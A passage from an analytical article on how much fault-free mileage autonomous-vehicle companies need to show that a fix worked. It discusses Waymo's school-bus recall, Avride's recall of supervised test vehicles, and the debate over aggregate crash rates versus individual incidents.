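The calculation also assumes that the company knows the old rate exactly. Often it has seen only one or two failures, and a single failure in the first 50,000 miles could have been an unlucky early one. If nothing has changed, a failure is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined distance. With *k* failures in *M* miles before the fix, the probability that none falls in the *m* miles afterwards is:

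*P* = (*M* / (*M* + *m*))^*k*

Setting this to 0.05 gives the distance the company has to drive without a recurrence:

| Evidence before the fix | Clean miles needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 50,000 miles | 950,000 |
| 3 failures in 150,000 miles | 257,000 |
| 10 failures in 500,000 miles | 175,000 |
| Rate known exactly | 150,000 |

After a single failure, 150,000 clean miles would be weak evidence that the engineers' fix had worked, because there would be a one-in-four chance of that result even if they had changed nothing.

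### Why the real test is harder

**Software updates** split the evidence for a fix across releases. If the ten vans receive a new release every two weeks, they drive only 14,000 miles on each one. A failure that still occurs once per 50,000 miles has about a 76% chance of not appearing in that distance. The company can combine miles from several releases only if it can argue that the later changes didn't affect the fix. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the same difficulty for crash rates.

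Testing for rare scenarios should be measured in encounters rather than miles. If the van mishandles 1 in 50 stopped school buses, the company needs about 150 encounters with stopped school buses. In the summer holidays, it could drive 150,000 miles and encounter hardly any. It could stage the encounters on a closed track within days, but that would test only the variations its engineers thought of.

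Failures with a shared cause come in clusters. Seven Waymo robotaxis entered the freeway roadworks on one day because they ran the same software and met similar conditions. Koopman and Widen call these common-cause failures and warn that a faulty update or a large power cut could affect hundreds of vehicles at once. A fleet may therefore drive a long way without trouble, then fail many times in an afternoon when the conditions return.

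A company should use the mileage calculation as a minimum, alongside evidence that engineers have found the cause and removed it.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

The case of Waymo's robotaxis passing stopped school buses shows how a repair can do what it was designed to do and still leave the hazard in place. The robotaxis had no supervisor on board, so the case is not relevant to supervisor lapses.

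According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. The ADS already had features to stop it from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, a robotaxi waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

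Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, three days before the first traffic citation. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more common and traced the cause. On 30 October a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it covered roughly 16 million miles from the first known event until the installation was complete.

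Waymo could have restricted its service in the meantime. The Austin school district asked it to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA asked whether it had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused to suspend service because it believed its software changes were sufficient. According to School Bus Fleet, the district counted five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said updates were in place. Installation had only begun that day, so some of the robotaxis involved may not have had the fix yet.

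A mileage test would have been falsely reassuring here. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet needed about 3.5 million miles without another citation to show that the rate had fallen. It could drive that far in less than two weeks, but the two weeks after 17 November included Thanksgiving, when American schools close for several days.

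The violations continued after the fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, up from 19 in early December. In at least one of these, on 12 January, the robotaxi passed the bus after a remote assistant misinformed it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) shows that the robotaxi had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The November fix was meant to keep the ADS from deciding on its own to drive on, and it may have worked as designed. Waymo also needed to make sure that one mistaken answer from a remote assistant couldn't send a robotaxi past a stopped bus.

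NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents known by then had happened after the software fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the incident total is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

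Even if most incidents came after the fix, the rate may have fallen. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks between the faulty release's wide deployment and the end of the installation, and 15 in the next 38 school weeks, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have dropped by about two-thirds. The published information doesn't show whether the rate fell, but it does show that the November fix didn't end the problem.

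Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a robotaxi can pass a stopped bus without being cited. The number of stopped school buses the fleet encountered in that time, and how many of them it passed, would be much better evidence.

A supervised test programme can make the same mistake if it tracks the fault it repaired instead of the hazard. For the delivery van, the indicator should be the share of stopped school buses it passes for any reason, including supervisor error. Until that share meets its threshold, supervisors could drive manually whenever they see a school bus.

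### Avride's recall

In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 supervised test vehicles because of sideways movements too sudden for operators to correct, months after it had installed software updates meant to fix them. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, it released three updates between 5 January and 26 March 2026 that resolved the problem by limiting sideways manoeuvres, and finished installing them on 27 April. NHTSA opened its investigation nine days later. Avride reviewed the incidents together with its disengagement data and near-miss records only after the agency requested more information on 26 June. On 13 August, its safety team identified the sideways movements as a distinct safety problem, and its safety board decided that a recall was necessary.

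Avride deserves credit for improving the software before a regulator asked. But the filing suggests that the company hadn't previously combined its crash, disengagement and near-miss records to assess this risk. With a routine monthly review, it might have recognised the pattern during the winter and restricted lane changes sooner. The timing mattered to passengers as well as other drivers, because Avride had been carrying the public in Dallas since December 2025, according to NHTSA.

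The filing omits the distance driven since April and whether the behaviour recurred, so outsiders can't check that the updates worked. Avride probably had enough data to show whether they did. If about 200 vehicles each drove 100 miles a day, they would have covered some 2.3 million miles between the end of installation and the recall. Testing for a failure that used to happen once every 150,000 miles would require only 450,000 miles without a recurrence.

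### Do crash rates matter more than single incidents?

Some people in the industry think regulators and the public pay too much attention to individual incidents. They argue that automated driving is meant to reduce deaths and injuries, so the crash rate across all miles should decide whether it continues. If robotaxis crash less than people do, suspending them sends passengers back to more dangerous cars. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it cited a record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Human drivers also pass school buses, and they were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

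Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, accepts that automated vehicles should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but treats this as one requirement among several. He imagines automation cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding vehicle that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject this, and argues that a low total shouldn't excuse a concentrated risk to one group. In his approach, a vehicle has to meet a separate threshold for each kind of safety, and a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

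The example is deliberately extreme. Someone who cares only about the total could still defend saving 30,000 lives, but should also want the fault at the crosswalks fixed, because that would save more. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether to stop or restrict the vehicles while engineers work on a fix. Completely shutting down a large service with a good record could do more harm than good. Austin's request was much narrower. It covered one city for a few hours on school days.

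New problems are also slow to show up in crash rates, as with Waymo's school-bus incidents, which involved no collisions. Koopman adds that past results can be a poor guide to future ones after a software update, as happened with Waymo's August 2025 release.

The argument from crash rates is weakest for supervised testing. Koopman and Widen put the American fatality rate at about one per 74 million miles. By the rule of three, a test fleet would have to drive 222 million miles without a death to show that it did better. A fleet of 200 vehicles driving six million miles a year in total would need 37 years to do that. Pausing a test fleet also has very little effect on other road users, because it rarely leaves anyone without transport, though the company loses time and data.
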